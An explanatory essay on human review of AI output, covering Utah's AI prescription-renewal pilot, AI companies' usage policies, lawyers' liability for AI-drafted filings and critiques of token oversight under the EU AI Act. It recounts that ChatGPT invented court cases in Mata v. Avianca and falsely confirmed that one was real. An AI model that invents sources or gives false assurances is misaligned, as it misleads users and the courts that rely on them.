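Utah's earlier pilot has higher stakes. Since January 2026, an AI system from Doctronic has handled renewals of about 190 drugs for chronic conditions. The drugs include psychiatric medicines and birth control, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah*. The AI cannot start a new treatment, change an existing one or renew controlled substances. Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program* reports that physicians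 will review the first 250 patients' cases in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards. If each of those 1,250 patients renewed one drug, physicians would review fewer than seven patients' cases per drug on average.

In April 2026, the state's medical licensing board wrote a letter strongly recommending that the pilot be suspended, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State’s Regulatory Sandbox Program*. Eleven of the board's 14 members signed it. Regulators refused the next day, arguing in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that the pilot already met the normal standard of care because a physician was still approving every renewal. They added that they received monthly reports and could change or cancel the pilot.

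The reply is convincing about the first phase if the physicians' review is as good as ordinary practice. It doesn't answer the objection to the later phases, when the AI will renew prescriptions before anyone reviews them. Results from the first phase will have to justify that step, and they will be weaker evidence if physicians tend to approve whatever the AI proposes.

TechTarget reported early data in which the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases and escalated the other 28% to a physician. According to slides from the State of Utah, reviewers agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other, and most disagreements involved mild risks. The slides also state that an independent evaluation had begun. The state also removed one drug from the list.

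When several decisions are defensible, comparing how often the AI agrees with clinicians to how often clinicians agree with each other makes more sense than setting a fixed target. If two physicians agree with each other only 90% of the time, an AI that agrees with one of them 95% of the time may be influencing that physician. Nolla's first stage could provide this comparison, since two physicians review each case.

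### What AI companies require of their customers

AI companies set conditions in usage policies that customers accept to use their models. The version of Anthropic's policy that took effect in September 2025 has special requirements for law, health care, insurance, finance, employment, housing, academic testing and journalism. If a customer uses Claude to advise people or make subjective decisions about them in these fields, a qualified professional must review the output before it goes out or becomes final, and the customer must tell people that AI was involved.

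These requirements apply when the output reaches consumers, not when businesses deal with each other. A bank that sends its clients investment advice written by Claude must have a professional check the advice first. The bank's analysts can use Claude for their own research without that check. General advice on sleep, diet or exercise doesn't count as health care.

OpenAI's October 2025 policy prohibits tailored advice that requires a licence, such as legal or medical advice, without "appropriate involvement by a licensed professional". It also prohibits automating high-stakes decisions without human review in areas such as credit, employment, insurance, medicine and essential government services. "Involvement" is vaguer than Anthropic's "review", and could cover a doctor who helped design a service but never saw a patient's answers.

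Neither policy stops people from asking a chatbot about their own symptoms or tenancy agreement. ChatGPT still answers such questions, and OpenAI trains and tests its models on health conversations. The only person reviewing the answer is then the one who asked, as in Bean and colleagues' study, and that person is often the least able to judge it.

Both policies rely on a qualified professional having the necessary context. A qualified financial adviser would understand a recommendation to buy bonds. To judge whether it suits the client, the adviser would also need to know that the client plans to buy a house next year. The policies set no minimum review time and don't guarantee that the professional is independent of whoever wants the output approved. The companies also have limited means of checking compliance. Anthropic has acknowledged that it can't see whether a person reviews what other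 companies' agents produce.

### Lawyers answer for what they sign

Courts give the clearest example of holding the user responsible. Under Rule 11 of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a lawyer who signs a filing certifies, after a reasonable inquiry, that its legal claims have support. The rule is much older than chatbots and applies no matter who or what wrote the draft.

In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), lawyers suing an airline cited six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. One of the lawyers had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real, and it answered yes. The judge fined the lawyers and their firm $5,000, explaining that lawyers may use reliable AI tools but remain responsible for the accuracy of their filings.

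England's High Court took the same view in 2025, when it considered two cases with false citations. In one, a solicitor had relied on research the client did with AI, and 18 of the 45 authorities cited did not exist. The court warned that lawyers who fail to check AI research against authoritative sources could face sanctions as severe as contempt proceedings.

The American Bar Association's 2024 guidance, Formal Opinion 512, makes the amount of checking depend on the tool and the task, which resembles the expected-loss rule. Looking up a citation takes a few minutes and catches nearly every invented case, so it is almost always worth doing.

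Lawyers have the context and authority to reject a draft, and they face personal penalties if they don't check it, yet false citations have continued to reach courts. In Marcoccia and colleagues' experiments, penalties likewise reduced people's deference to wrong AI answers but didn't eliminate it. A fabricated case is also easy to prove, whereas an AI draft that cites ten real cases but leaves out the best argument would probably satisfy Rule 11, and the client might lose without anyone noticing why.

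### Sign-off without scrutiny

Critics argue that rules like these lead people to approve a system's output without checking it. Ben Green's *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examined 41 such policies and concluded that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect of them. The requirement can then make a flawed system look safe and shift the blame to the person who approved its output.

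Some organisations seem to treat the EU's staffing duty as paperwork. *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss*, published by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, warns that many teams point to an organisational chart as proof of oversight. Another IAPP article, *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, quotes an expert who complains that people see human oversight as a "panacea" and stop worrying about the AI.

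McClune (2026), in the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, argues that workplaces penalise the person the AI Act relies on, the one who overrides the system. A hypothetical example illustrates the problem. A claims handler who must close 80 files in an eight-hour day has six minutes for each. If judging a file properly takes 20 minutes, the handler can judge at most 24 properly, and only by leaving the other 56 untouched. The handler is formally allowed to disagree with the system, but would miss the target by taking the time to do so.

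Making people aware of automation bias may not help much either. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) argue in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that the Act's focus on providers does not adequately address how a system's design and the setting in which people use it cause the bias. A provider can put a warning on the screen, but the employer decides how many files a person has to close. Article 26 gives the employer some responsibility, so the gap is narrower than it would be under Article 14 alone.

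Regulators have partly anticipated the criticism. The EU's data protection authorities don't count a token reviewer as human involvement, and the FDA won't accept a clinician's review as a safeguard when there is no time for it. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published its *Human oversight guideline* to help organisations apply Article 14. Utah has brought in an independent evaluator for the renewals pilot and invited the medical board to examine how often physicians and the AI agree.

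These replies improve the conditions for review, but Articles 14 and 26 don't require anyone to measure whether reviewers catch errors. Green proposes that a government agency should have to show that human oversight works before relying on it. An insurer could do this fairly easily by planting known errors in its claims files. A ministry that wanted AI advice on closing a programme would find it much harder, because it would first have to agree on which recommendations were wrong.
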